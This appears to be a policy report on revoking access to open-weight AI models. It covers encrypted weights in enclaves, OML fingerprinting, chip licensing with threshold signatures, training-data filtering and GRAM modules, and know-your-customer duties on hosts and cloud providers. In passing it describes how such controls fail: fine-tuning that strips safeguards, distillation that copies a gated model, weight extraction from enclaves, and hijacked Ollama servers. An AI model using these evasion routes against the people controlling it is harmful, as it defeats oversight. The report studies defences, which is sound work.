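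Such a trial could not measure how often real recipients would leak a model that many other people wanted. Developers with gated releases could help measure this by publishing how many copies they gave out and how many leaked, much as NIH publishes dbGaP violations.

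## Whether access to released weights can be revoked

A developer that traces a leaked model to the right person still cannot switch off that person's copy, because anyone with readable weights and a machine that can run them can use the model without permission. Revoking access therefore requires denying the user either readable weights or the machine. A developer cannot do either once users have their own readable copies, so any such control has to be in place before users receive the weights or the chips.

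An off switch cannot depend on a shutdown command, because the machine's owner can block it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only reliable off switch is a permission that expires. The machine works while its permission is valid, and the authority revokes access by not renewing it. If permissions last 90 days and renewals are spread evenly over that period, a machine keeps working for an average of 45 days after the authority decides to stop it. Shorter permissions reduce this delay, but a hospital that loses its connection for a week might then be unable to use its model.

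### Ending a licence or removing the download

A developer can end the licence under which people use its model, as California's transparency law originally required when a licensee removed a label. The licensee's copy still works, but using it becomes unlawful, which may be enough to stop a company with customers and a reputation. Ending the licence does little to stop a user the developer cannot identify.

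After removing the files from Hugging Face, a developer can also publish a safer replacement. The UK AI Security Institute suggests this would make the harmful version obsolete sooner. Most users would probably switch if the new model worked better, but people who want the dangerous ability have a reason to keep the old one. Even a very large model is easy to keep. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes fit on an ordinary hard drive, and someone with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could send a copy in about 31 hours.

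Users can still inspect, modify and run the model offline after either measure, so it remains an open-weight model.

### Encrypted weights in a secure enclave

A developer could instead distribute weights that users cannot read. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot see its contents. Through remote attestation, the hardware provides signed proof that it is running particular, unaltered software. Together they allow the following arrangement:

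1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the encrypted file, which anyone may copy.
2. A user's machine starts the developer's approved software inside the enclave. The processor computes a short digest of that software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The developer's server checks the signature and the digest. If both are correct, it sends a decryption key that only this enclave can use.
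4. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model and gives the user only the output.
5. When the key expires, the enclave deletes it and asks for another. The developer revokes access by refusing.

The last step requires either a clock that the owner cannot turn back or a count of the work the enclave has done. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter version in which the enclave also checks for permission before each answer.

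All of this depends on the manufacturer having built the enclave correctly and on protection against side channels, which are indirect leaks through things like timing or power use. Cloud companies use enclaves to reassure customers that the company's own staff cannot read their data. With released weights, the attacker may be the machine's owner, who can open the case and experiment for months. As with a gated download, one failure can be enough, because a person who extracts the decrypted weights can copy them to ordinary machines, where they run without a key.

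The largest models are also hard to fit into enclaves. Cheng and colleagues considered enclaves on general-purpose processors ready for use, but said that no commercial graphics processors (GPUs) could protect models with billions of parameters in this way. By April 2025, some GPUs had this kind of protection, according to Petrie and colleagues, but it did not yet cover work spread across several GPUs. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this. K3 would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights, so the protection would have to cover every chip and the links between them.

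Users of an encrypted model keep their prompts private and can work offline until the key expires. They cannot inspect the weights, and they can fine-tune the model only if the approved software supports it. An encrypted model is therefore closer to a hosted model on the customer's premises and does not qualify as open-weight.

The same hardware could also guarantee that nobody will revoke access. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could give another country "irrevocable private black box access" to a model on particular devices. That country could keep using the model but not copy it or remove its safeguards.

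### Permission for each use

Cheng and colleagues, who include researchers from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, want people to be able to download a model freely but need its owner's permission for every request. They call this OML, for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". In the ideal version:

1. The user's computer converts the prompt into a short code, which is tied to that prompt but need not reveal it.
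2. The owner decides whether to approve the request and, if so, signs the code with a secret key to make a token.
3. The user's computer enters the prompt and the token into the model together.
4. The model gives a useful answer if the token is valid, and a poor answer or none if it is not.

The owner could cut off a user at the next request without having read any earlier ones, though it would still know when and how often the user made requests. Because each token works for only one prompt, users could not collect tokens in advance and so could not work offline.

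The simplest way to make a model require a token is to put a program in front of it that checks the token. But a user who can read the program can delete the check and still run the model. The developer must therefore mix the check so thoroughly into the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model. One of several methods Cheng and colleagues examine is to scatter disguised checks through the software. This adds almost no computation, but nobody can prove that it is secure, and a skilled programmer may eventually undo it.

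Fully homomorphic encryption gives much stronger protection. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so the weights stay encrypted even while the model runs, and only the owner can decrypt the answer. However, it typically requires 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between about three hours and 12 days. In the version that Cheng and colleagues describe, the owner could also read the answers it decrypted, so users would lose much of the privacy they wanted from a local model.

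Cheng and colleagues also prove that no OML scheme can be perfectly secure against an opponent with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the opponent can train a copy of the model on those answers, as in distillation. Under the conditions of their proof, the number of answers that suffices for a copy grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the copier will accept. Halving the error takes about four times as many answers. To prevent copying, the owner has to limit how many answers it authorises, and users can pool theirs. For a popular model, a limit low enough to prevent copying might be too low to serve the owner's customers.

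OML 1.0, the version that was built, checks for unauthorised use afterwards rather than requiring permission in advance. It uses fingerprints, secret prompts that the developer has trained the model to answer in a particular way. Companies that host the model sign a licence, pay a deposit and agree to report every use. Inspectors send the secret prompts to the companies' public services. If the model gives the expected answer and the company has no record of permission for that request, the company loses its deposit.

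If a host fails to report a share α of its requests, *n* independent inspections catch it with probability 1 − (1 − α)^*n*. A host that hides 10% of its requests has a 99.5% chance of being caught in 50 inspections. In tests on a model with about 7 billion parameters, adding around 1,000 fingerprints caused little loss of accuracy. With up to 2,000 fingerprints, about half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning. If only half survived and inspectors did not know which, their chance of catching that host in 50 inspections would fall to about 92%.

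Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" because it detects violations after they happen. It gives commercial hosts a reason to obey, but a person who runs the model privately offers no public service that others can inspect and has no deposit to lose. Users can inspect, modify and run the OML 1.0 weights offline, so the model is still open-weight, but its owner cannot revoke a private copy.

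### Withholding part of the model

A developer could publish most of a model but keep a small, necessary part, such as its last few layers, on a server or in an enclave. The developer could then revoke a user's access by no longer running that part for them. Cheng and colleagues propose a hybrid that surrounds a small protected core with disguised software.

If the missing part is on a server, users cannot work offline, and the model may be slow because it needs all its layers, and so the server, for every token. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 500-token answer involves 25 seconds of waiting. Users can inspect and modify the published layers, but the model is not open-weight in the usual sense because they do not have a complete working copy.

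The published layers would contain most of what the model had learned, so someone could replace the missing layers with new ones and train only those. If the developer withholds fewer layers, the protected part takes less compute to run but is probably also easier to replace.

An operator could also revoke access to one ability instead of the whole model. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) gave each user a profile that reduces the capacity of selected parts of the network. An operator could remove one user's access to the model's biology abilities, for example, without changing what the model does for anyone else. They adapted a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to have 84 adjustable parts with ten settings each, which gives 10^84 profiles.

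Vanagas and colleagues chose profiles, or settings for the parts of a model, that suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity on one set of test questions. On questions they had set aside, the effect fell by half or more, and the cybersecurity profile did not suppress that knowledge at all. Even a reliable version would not control a downloaded model, because someone with the weights could return every part to its full setting or retrain the model. Vanagas and colleagues therefore assume that users can only send requests.

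### Chips that need a renewable licence

Even if users have readable weights, an authority can revoke access by controlling the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a cryptographic key unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until its owner gets another licence.

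A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would use up a licence for 10^21 operations in about 12 days of continuous use. If it were in use only a quarter of the time, the licence would last about 46 days. An authority that stopped issuing licences would therefore not know exactly when each chip would stop. Owners might also save up licences beforehand, unless the authority limited how many they could hold.

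Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, argues that a software update could add licensing to existing chips within a year if they had these features:

- firmware verification, which prevents the owner from installing software without the licence check;
- rollback protection, which prevents a return to an older version;
- secure memory that keeps its contents without power, so that the chip can remember which licences it has used.

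Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, appears from public documentation to have all of them. But the update would work only on chips that received it. A manufacturer could install it before sale, but a smuggler who already had the chips would have no reason to install it.

FlexHEG, the proposal Gomes builds on, would add stronger physical protection. If someone tried to open the sealed enclosure around the chip, the device would erase its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. The security processor might require an update every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes FlexHEG as conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider ways to retrofit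 existing hardware.

A licence applies to a whole chip, so if an authority refuses to renew it because the owner is running a dangerous model, the chip also stops doing the owner's other work, such as weather forecasting. To stop only the model, the chip would have to recognise it. A list of forbidden files would not work for long, because changing a single weight changes the digest that identifies the file. A list of approved models would be harder to evade, but anyone who fine-tuned a model would need approval for the new version.

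If the weights are readable and a licensed chip can run any model, users can inspect and modify the model and run it offline until the chip's licence expires. The model is still open-weight, although its users depend on whoever licenses their chips. Petrie and colleagues also describe a rule under which models trained with more than a certain amount of computing could never leave FlexHEG devices unencrypted, so those models would not be open-weight.

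Old chips limit what licensing can achieve. If owners retired a quarter of the remaining chips each year, 42% would still be in use after three years. A group that wanted to run K3 would need only a few dozen chips. Licensing could therefore restrict large hosts and large training runs long before it could stop a small, determined group. Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG could govern only the most computationally demanding AI. A chip also could not detect whether someone searching for software flaws intended to repair them or exploit them.

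US legislation has focused on locating chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify their location but would not allow anyone to disable them, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Nvidia already has a tool that verifies the identity and location of more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

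Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the Act, wants to go further. Reuters reported that he earlier planned to prevent chips from starting up without a proper export licence. He now says he will propose operating licences for advanced chips next year, which each chip would have to verify before connecting. Industry support is uncertain. Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the location requirement, but the semiconductor industry's association had called the Act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable.

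The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Can users inspect the weights? | Can users modify the model? | Can users run it offline? | Is it still open-weight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the licence or removing downloads | Yes | Yes, though a licence may forbid it | Yes, though a licence may forbid it | Yes |
| Encrypted weights in an enclave | No | Only as the approved software allows | Until the key expires | No |
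| OML with permission for each use | Not in a form that works without permission | Not freely | No | No |
| OML 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Part of the model kept on a server | Only the published part | Only the published part | No | No |
| Licensed chips with readable weights | Yes | Yes, unless the chip runs only approved models | Until the licence runs out | Yes |
| Licensed chips with encrypted weights | No | Only as the chip's rules allow | Until the licence runs out | No |

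### Who holds the keys

Anyone who can refuse to renew a permission can also stop users who have done nothing wrong. With an enclave, the developer that issues the decryption keys holds that power. If the developer went bankrupt and its server shut down, every copy would stop working at the next renewal, even though nobody had decided to revoke access. Users and developers must also trust the chip's manufacturer, because anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could forge an attestation and trick the developer into sending the decryption key to an ordinary computer. With licensed chips, whoever signs the licences holds the power to stop users. That might be a manufacturer, a government or a group of governments.

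Petrie and colleagues suggest that licences could require signatures from all or a majority of a group of governments. A threshold signature can enforce this rule by dividing the signing key among several holders, so that at least a set number of them must act together to produce a valid signature.

Suppose a renewal needs signatures from five of nine holders. If four refuse, the other five can still renew, so it takes five refusals to stop the model. If a renewal needs seven signatures, three refusals are enough. In general, if *k* of *n* holders must sign, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop the model.

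Holders may also fail to sign by accident, because of a power cut or a change of government, for example. The last column below assumes that each holder independently has a 5% chance of failing to sign at each renewal:

| Signatures needed out of nine | Refusals that stop the model | Chance of an accidental stop per renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Practically zero |
| 5 | 5 | 0.003% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.8% |
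| 9 | 1 | 37% |

With quarterly renewals, requiring seven of the nine signatures would accidentally stop a model in about 3% of years. A high threshold makes it easier to stop a dangerous model but also lets a few governments cut off everyone else, while a low threshold lets a few holders keep a model running despite the others' objections. These figures hold only if the holders are independent. If three of the nine answer to the same government, that government alone can stop a model that needs seven signatures.

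Gomes wants several independent parties to authorise any shutdown. Expiring licences make that harder to guarantee, because the parties who sign renewals can stop a model by doing nothing. Requiring five of nine signatures for renewal would satisfy him better than requiring seven, since five signers, rather than three, would have to refuse before the model stopped. A server could instead renew licences automatically unless enough signers objected, but whoever ran the server could then switch the model off.

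Petrie and colleagues would also limit the keyholders' power with a baseline ruleset, a list of computations that a chip always allows, even without a licence. It could cover small groups of chips, or models that authorities had signed as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved model whatever the keyholders did. But if researchers later found that the model was dangerous, nobody could reliably revoke the approval. Depending on the size limit, an exempt group of chips might also be able to run K3.

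### Keeping dangerous abilities out of the weights

Developers cannot take back an ability once they have published a model that has it, so they may try to remove dangerous abilities before release. The published model can then be fully open-weight, with no keys or special chips. But legitimate users lose those abilities too, and the developer has to identify the dangers in advance.

One method is to filter dangerous documents out of the training data. In the UK AI Security Institute's joint experiments, this held up far better against hostile fine-tuning than defences applied later. Casper and colleagues report that filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, but the filter also removed many harmless documents.

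Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one version of filtering training data was ineffective on gpt-oss. They conclude that removing data about a whole field of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection, while removing toxic language or a narrow scientific topic does not. Filtering is especially difficult for cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

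No filter catches everything, and one that finds 99% of a million dangerous documents still leaves 10,000 in the training data. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each document, need stricter filtering. An attacker can also fine-tune the model later on the material that was filtered out.

Tamper-resistant training lets a model learn from ordinary data, then is meant to suppress its dangerous abilities in a way that fine-tuning cannot easily reverse. Casper and colleagues write that fine-tuning can still undo these methods, so they can at best make tampering sufficiently burdensome. In May 2026 the Financial Times found that people could remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safety training, according to the *Frontier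 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

Raising the cost of an attack from $100 to $10,000 would deter many individuals. But one person who paid it could publish the altered model for everyone else to download for free. Tamper resistance therefore has to withstand attacks by the most capable person willing to share the result.

The modular training that Amodei mentioned is an alternative to both methods. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, developed by researchers at AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere. GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of a language model, alongside the much larger part that all subjects share.

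Their main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each subject's modules had about 49 million parameters in total. Training worked as follows:

1. On general text, training always updated the shared part. One time in five, the researchers also switched on a randomly chosen module, so that the shared part learned to work with or without it.
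2. On text about a restricted subject, the shared part and that subject's module were both active. Training always updated the module but updated the shared part only half the time, so more of the specialised knowledge collected in the module.
3. After training, the researchers could delete any module and with it much of the model's ability in that subject.

The researchers trained the model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each restricted subject. To measure what remained after a deletion, they compared the model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on virology text means that the model predicts such text as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. Much of the score reflects general skill with language, so it does not mean that 60% of the dangerous knowledge remains.

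GRAM performed about as well as filtering at keeping permitted abilities and removing the others. When only half the training data had subject labels, GRAM did better than filtering. It scored 0.60 on the deleted subjects, where lower is better, and filtering scored 0.85. The filter let through unlabelled virology papers, for example, as general text. With GRAM, much of what the model learned from those papers seems to have gone into the virology module anyway. This difference matters because nobody can label real training data perfectly.

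The researchers then tried to restore the deleted abilities by fine-tuning on 512 passages, or about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while a method that suppressed knowledge after ordinary training lost most of its effect. Roland and colleagues say this tested only a limited opponent, and expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore the abilities even in a filtered model.

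GRAM also needs fewer training runs when a developer wants several versions of a model. It produced five versions with different abilities in one run, while filtering required five. A developer could publish the model without its virology module and host the complete version for vetted researchers, whose access it could revoke. People who downloaded the public version could inspect, modify and run it offline. The profiles that Vanagas and colleagues tested depended on a setting that users could change, but here the module would be missing from the downloaded file.

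Nobody has shown that this works for a leading model. In tests on models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, removal was more effective in larger models, but K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. Roland and colleagues trained each model of 2 billion parameters or more only once. They measured how well the models predicted text, which may not show exactly how much the models could help with a dangerous task. They also do not know whether later training to follow instructions would strengthen or weaken the separation.

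Even if the method works at that scale, it cannot cleanly separate abilities that overlap. Deleting a cybersecurity module might prevent some attacks, but it would also stop a small company from using the downloaded model to look for flaws in its own software. The company would need the hosted version, and the developer could revoke that access.

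## What duties on hosts and cloud providers would reach

A government that cannot revoke readable weights can still impose duties on companies that run models for customers or rent out machines. People without the hardware to run a large model depend on these companies, which can refuse them service. The effect of these duties would depend on how much open-model use takes place on hosted or rented machines, and on how readily users would switch to unregulated companies.

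### How a host could control its own customers

A host can identify and monitor its customers without any help from the model's developer. Suppose a small company sells access to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published under a permissive licence. The company could work like this:

1. A new customer gives an email address and a payment card. Customers who want to send a very large number of requests, or to use a model with strong hacking abilities, also show a passport or company documents.
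2. Each request arrives with the customer's credential. One classifier checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and another checks the answer before it leaves the server.
3. The host records which accounts trigger the classifiers, and its staff examine those that do so repeatedly.
4. If the staff find misuse, they close the account and refuse new accounts that use the same card or documents.

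The classifiers are separate from the model, so they still work even if someone has trained the model not to refuse. A host can use classifiers released by OpenAI or Mistral instead of building its own.

Even so, hosts do not seem to screen everything. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, describes a review of the published documentation of five prominent hosts: Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI. None documented a mandatory classifier for every prompt and answer. Those that offered classifiers generally let customers configure them, call them separately or build them into their own products. The review would miss any screening that hosts do not disclose publicly. But hosts have commercial reasons not to screen. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block paying customers who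 have done nothing wrong, and a scandal would probably hurt the model's developer as much as the host.

Some users rent a machine from a cloud company and install the model themselves. The cloud company then knows who pays and for how many hours, but it does not normally read what the customer types into the model. Many hosts also rent their processors from cloud companies, which then know the host but not the host's customers. A duty on cloud companies alone would therefore not identify those customers.

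### Egan and Heim's proposal for large training runs

The best-known plan for customer checks at cloud companies covers model training. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require checks on customers who rent enough computing power to build a leading model. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which they estimated cost about $50 million. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they could calculate a customer's total computing use without looking at its data.

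As a customer approached the threshold, the cloud company would collect the customer's registration documents and the names of its directors. It would also record the identities, nationalities and home addresses of the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the business. It would check these details against government registers and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would watch for changes in use and report customers who matched the government's high-risk profiles. Egan and Heim prefer this to controlling chip exports alone because a government cannot take back an exported chip, whereas a cloud company can stop renting one out at any time.

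Egan and Heim modeled their scheme on banking rules, which worked poorly at first. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers also learned to split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer could similarly split a training run among several accounts or cloud companies. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies share information to catch this, although US competition law may restrict such sharing. Compliance with financial-crime rules cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost far less because it would apply to only a handful of customers.

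A threshold that high would not cover people who only run a model, and Egan and Heim deliberately left inference for later work. A server with eight chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would have to run constantly for about 40 years to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. With chips ten times as fast, it would still need four years.

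A threshold low enough to cover a single server would also cover universities, film studios and thousands of ordinary businesses, and the cloud company would learn little about what they were doing. Egan and Heim acknowledge that customers' stated purposes are hard to verify, and that some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing that they cannot inspect themselves. The type of cluster and the way its chips are connected can help a cloud company distinguish a training run from other work, but would not help it distinguish a hospital running Kimi K3 from a fraud ring running the same model.

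### What became of the idea in US law

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a broader duty. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the proposal would also have let the department restrict access for certain foreign people or countries, and required cloud companies to report foreigners known to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

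The proposed identification duty applied to foreign customers generally, so it would have covered a foreigner who rented even one server to run an open-weight model. It would probably not have covered a foreigner who used the same model through a host, because the proposal concerned computing resources on which customers run their own software, and a host's customers only send prompts.

Critics objected to the amount of information cloud companies would have to collect and report. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, CDT, a US digital-rights organisation, pointed out that the companies would have to ask Americans for proof of their status to find out who was foreign. They would also have had to keep foreign customers' payment details and telephone numbers, and record the internet address and time of every visit. CDT argued that the reports on model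 training would break the Stored Communications Act, a US law that forbids cloud companies to hand over subscriber information without a subpoena or other legal process.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the proposed rule. The proposal rested on two executive orders, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked one of them, the Biden administration's order on AI, in January 2025. The other, on malicious cyber activity, dates from the end of Trump's first term and provided the basis for identifying customers.

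A Commerce Department rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing to companies from China or certain other countries. Chip suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre serves such companies. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier that gets no answer is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for the restricted companies.

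This is a know-your-customer duty, but it concerns the customer's nationality and applies only above a threshold equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The memory of 750 H100s could hold 41 copies of K3, so a Chinese company could rent enough chips to run K3 many times over without triggering the rule. A British fraudster would not trigger it however many chips they rented. The same rule formally ended the unenforced 2025 controls on exporting closed models' weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

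US law therefore still seems to impose no general duty on hosts to identify the people who use open-weight models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest hosts to be able to suspend accounts, but not to find out who holds them.

### What investigators could obtain

Most of the criminal use of AI that companies and governments have documented involved closed models, according to RUSI. This may be partly because OpenAI and Anthropic search their own records for criminals and publish what they find, while nobody does the same for models on private machines. RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before serious criminals use them routinely.

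The evidence available to an investigator with the necessary legal powers would depend on where the model ran:

| Where the model ran | What might exist | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| On a host's servers | Account details, payments and internet addresses, and prompts and answers if the host keeps them | The host |
| On a rented machine | The renter's identity and payments, hours of use, and files on the machine | The cloud company, though it may be unable to read encrypted files |
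| On the user's own machine | Model files and any prompts or answers the user saved | The user |
| On a hijacked machine | Traces of the intruder's connection | The machine's owner, who may not have noticed |

A court can order a company to hand over conversations it has stored. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes how a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. A host that deletes prompts immediately would have only its account records to hand over, so a duty to verify customers would be of limited use to the police without a duty to keep some logs. But those logs would also include every honest customer's private business.

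If a suspect runs the model on their own machine, the police first have to identify them in some other way. They can then seize the machine, but it may be encrypted or contain no record of what its owner asked. Buying the hardware for a large model leaves other evidence. RUSI estimates that the hardware to run K3 costs £220,000 to £260,000, and if a criminal group spent that much on AI chips, at least one supplier would remember the order.

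Criminals can also use hardware that belongs to somebody else. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying open-weight models on internet-accessible machines running Ollama, a popular program for using models on one's own hardware. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports their warning that hackers could take over such machines and use them to produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation. In hundreds of cases someone had explicitly removed the model's safeguards. The researchers could read the standing instructions given to about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of these could enable harmful activity. That is under 2% of all the models observed, but the researchers could not read the instructions for the other three-quarters. An investigator who traced a phishing campaign to one of these machines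 might find only its owner, who would also be a victim.

### Which models need a data centre

Duties on hosts and cloud companies only matter for models that people cannot easily run at home, and the main obstacle is memory. The weights take up the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight to give bytes. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, therefore needs

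1.05 × 10^12 × 4 / 8 = 525 × 10^9 bytes, or 525 GB.

An AI accelerator, a chip designed for this work, often has 80 GB of memory. The weights alone take up 525 GB, so they need seven accelerators. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so an operator would probably use a standard server with eight.

| Parameters | Weights at four bits each | Hardware that can hold the weights |
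|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | A laptop with 128 GB of memory, or one 80 GB accelerator |
| 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | Seven 80 GB accelerators |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | Eighteen 80 GB accelerators, or eight newer ones with at least 175 GB each |

RUSI puts the cost of renting eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, enough to run K3, at £31,000 to £34,000 a month. At those prices, buying the hardware would become cheaper than renting after roughly six to nine months, ignoring electricity and staff. Few individuals would buy the chips or rent them for a month. But a criminal who could rent the same machine by the hour would pay a little over £2,000 for a weekend, a modest expense for a profitable fraud. The cloud company would have a record of the rental but might have no reason to look at it.

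Memory is also less of a barrier to someone who can wait. Software can keep part of a model in a computer's cheaper ordinary memory, or on its disk, and move pieces to the processor as needed. This may be far too slow for a company with thousands of customers, but it could be fast enough for an attacker who leaves a machine running all week to search for one serious software flaw.

Duties on hosts and cloud providers would not reach models small enough for people to run on their own computers. The Atlantic Council reported in July 2026 that more than thirty new laptops with up to 128 GB of memory would go on sale that autumn, and that they could run models of about 120 billion parameters offline. Many image generators need much less memory. The altered image models behind much AI-generated child sexual abuse material can run on a gaming computer, so rules for hosts would miss a large part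 of one of the best-documented harms from open models.

### How long the hardware barrier lasts

The barrier protects against a dangerous ability only until a model small enough to run on a personal computer has it. The ability has to appear first in an open-weight model of any size, and then in one that small.

The lag between closed and open models can now be short. In mid-July 2026, Moonshot's open-weight model K3 ranked fourth among all models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, according to the Atlantic Council. Only Claude Fable 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 scored higher. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot published K3's weights in late July, so by this measure the open model came about seven weeks after the first closed model that outscored it. This comparison covers one release on one index, and the combined score may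 hide larger gaps in particular skills. It also leaves out models that companies share only with selected partners. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that open models could soon match Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber in cybersecurity.

How soon an AI ability moves from data centres to personal computers seems to depend heavily on the ability. In August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b nearly matched one of the company's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge. At four bits per parameter, it takes up only about 60 GB, so a well-equipped personal computer can run it. Small models may take longer to catch up at finding and exploiting chains of software flaws, which requires long, reliable work as well as knowledge.

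Suppose a 1-trillion-parameter open model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack today, and a 100-billion-parameter model will be able to do the same in 18 months. Duties on hosts would make the attack harder until then, which would give defenders time to repair vulnerable software. After that, attackers could run the smaller model on a laptop, so the duties would no longer restrict this kind of attack, though they would still apply to newer and larger models.

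### Estimating how much use the duties would cover

Three shares determine how much open-model use a duty on hosts would cover:

coverage = hosted share × share within the jurisdiction × share that does not move away

If hosts handle 80% of use, 70% of that takes place with hosts that the law can reach, and 75% of those users stay after the duty begins, coverage is

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.42, or 42%.

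These percentages are only an illustration. There seem to be no public figures for how open-model use divides between hosts, rented machines and owned hardware. The SentinelOne and Censys study found about 30% of machines in China and 20% in the United States, which gives a hint about location. But those machines were self-run and exposed to the internet, so they may not resemble commercial hosts. The study also could not detect machines behind a firewall. If American law reached only 20% of hosted use, a duty imposed only by the United States would cover 12% of all use instead of 42%.

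Extending the duty to rented machines would raise total coverage to about 50%, if another 15% of use took place on them and the other shares stayed the same. For the additional 8%, the cloud company could verify the customer's identity but could not normally screen prompts.

A duty's coverage also depends on whether one counts requests or users. A single company's automated system can send more requests than 10,000 hobbyists, so a duty might cover most requests but a minority of users. Neither figure would measure how much harm the duty prevented.

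### Why malicious users would leave first

An honest customer has little reason to leave a host that starts checking identities. Showing a passport takes a few minutes, and the classifiers rarely block her requests. If moving her company's software to another host would take a day's work worth £200, she will probably stay. A fraudster would have to do the same work, but if staying gives him a 5% chance of losing an operation worth £20,000, it costs him £1,000 on average, so he has good reason to move. Another host can run the same weights, so he does not have to accept a worse model.

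Other laws also discourage honest companies from moving to foreign hosts. Compare the Cloud's *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* notes that sending personal data to a Chinese developer's hosted service counts as a restricted international transfer under British data-protection law. A British accountancy firm would have to comply with those restrictions before sending personal data to a host in China. A criminal would ignore them, and could also hijack other people's machines or open accounts with stolen identities.

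Some honest users would leave too, such as a journalist protecting a source or a company that does not want a host to read its plans. Large, legitimate businesses also move when enough money is at stake. After the United States restricted chip exports to China, demand for the chips rose in Southeast Asia, where data centres offered Chinese companies the computing they could no longer buy at home, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. Many of the companies apparently thought this was lawful, though the Commerce Department now claims its rules have forbidden it since 2023. The case shows that large users can relocate quickly when the alternative seems legal, but it is weaker evidence about small customers.

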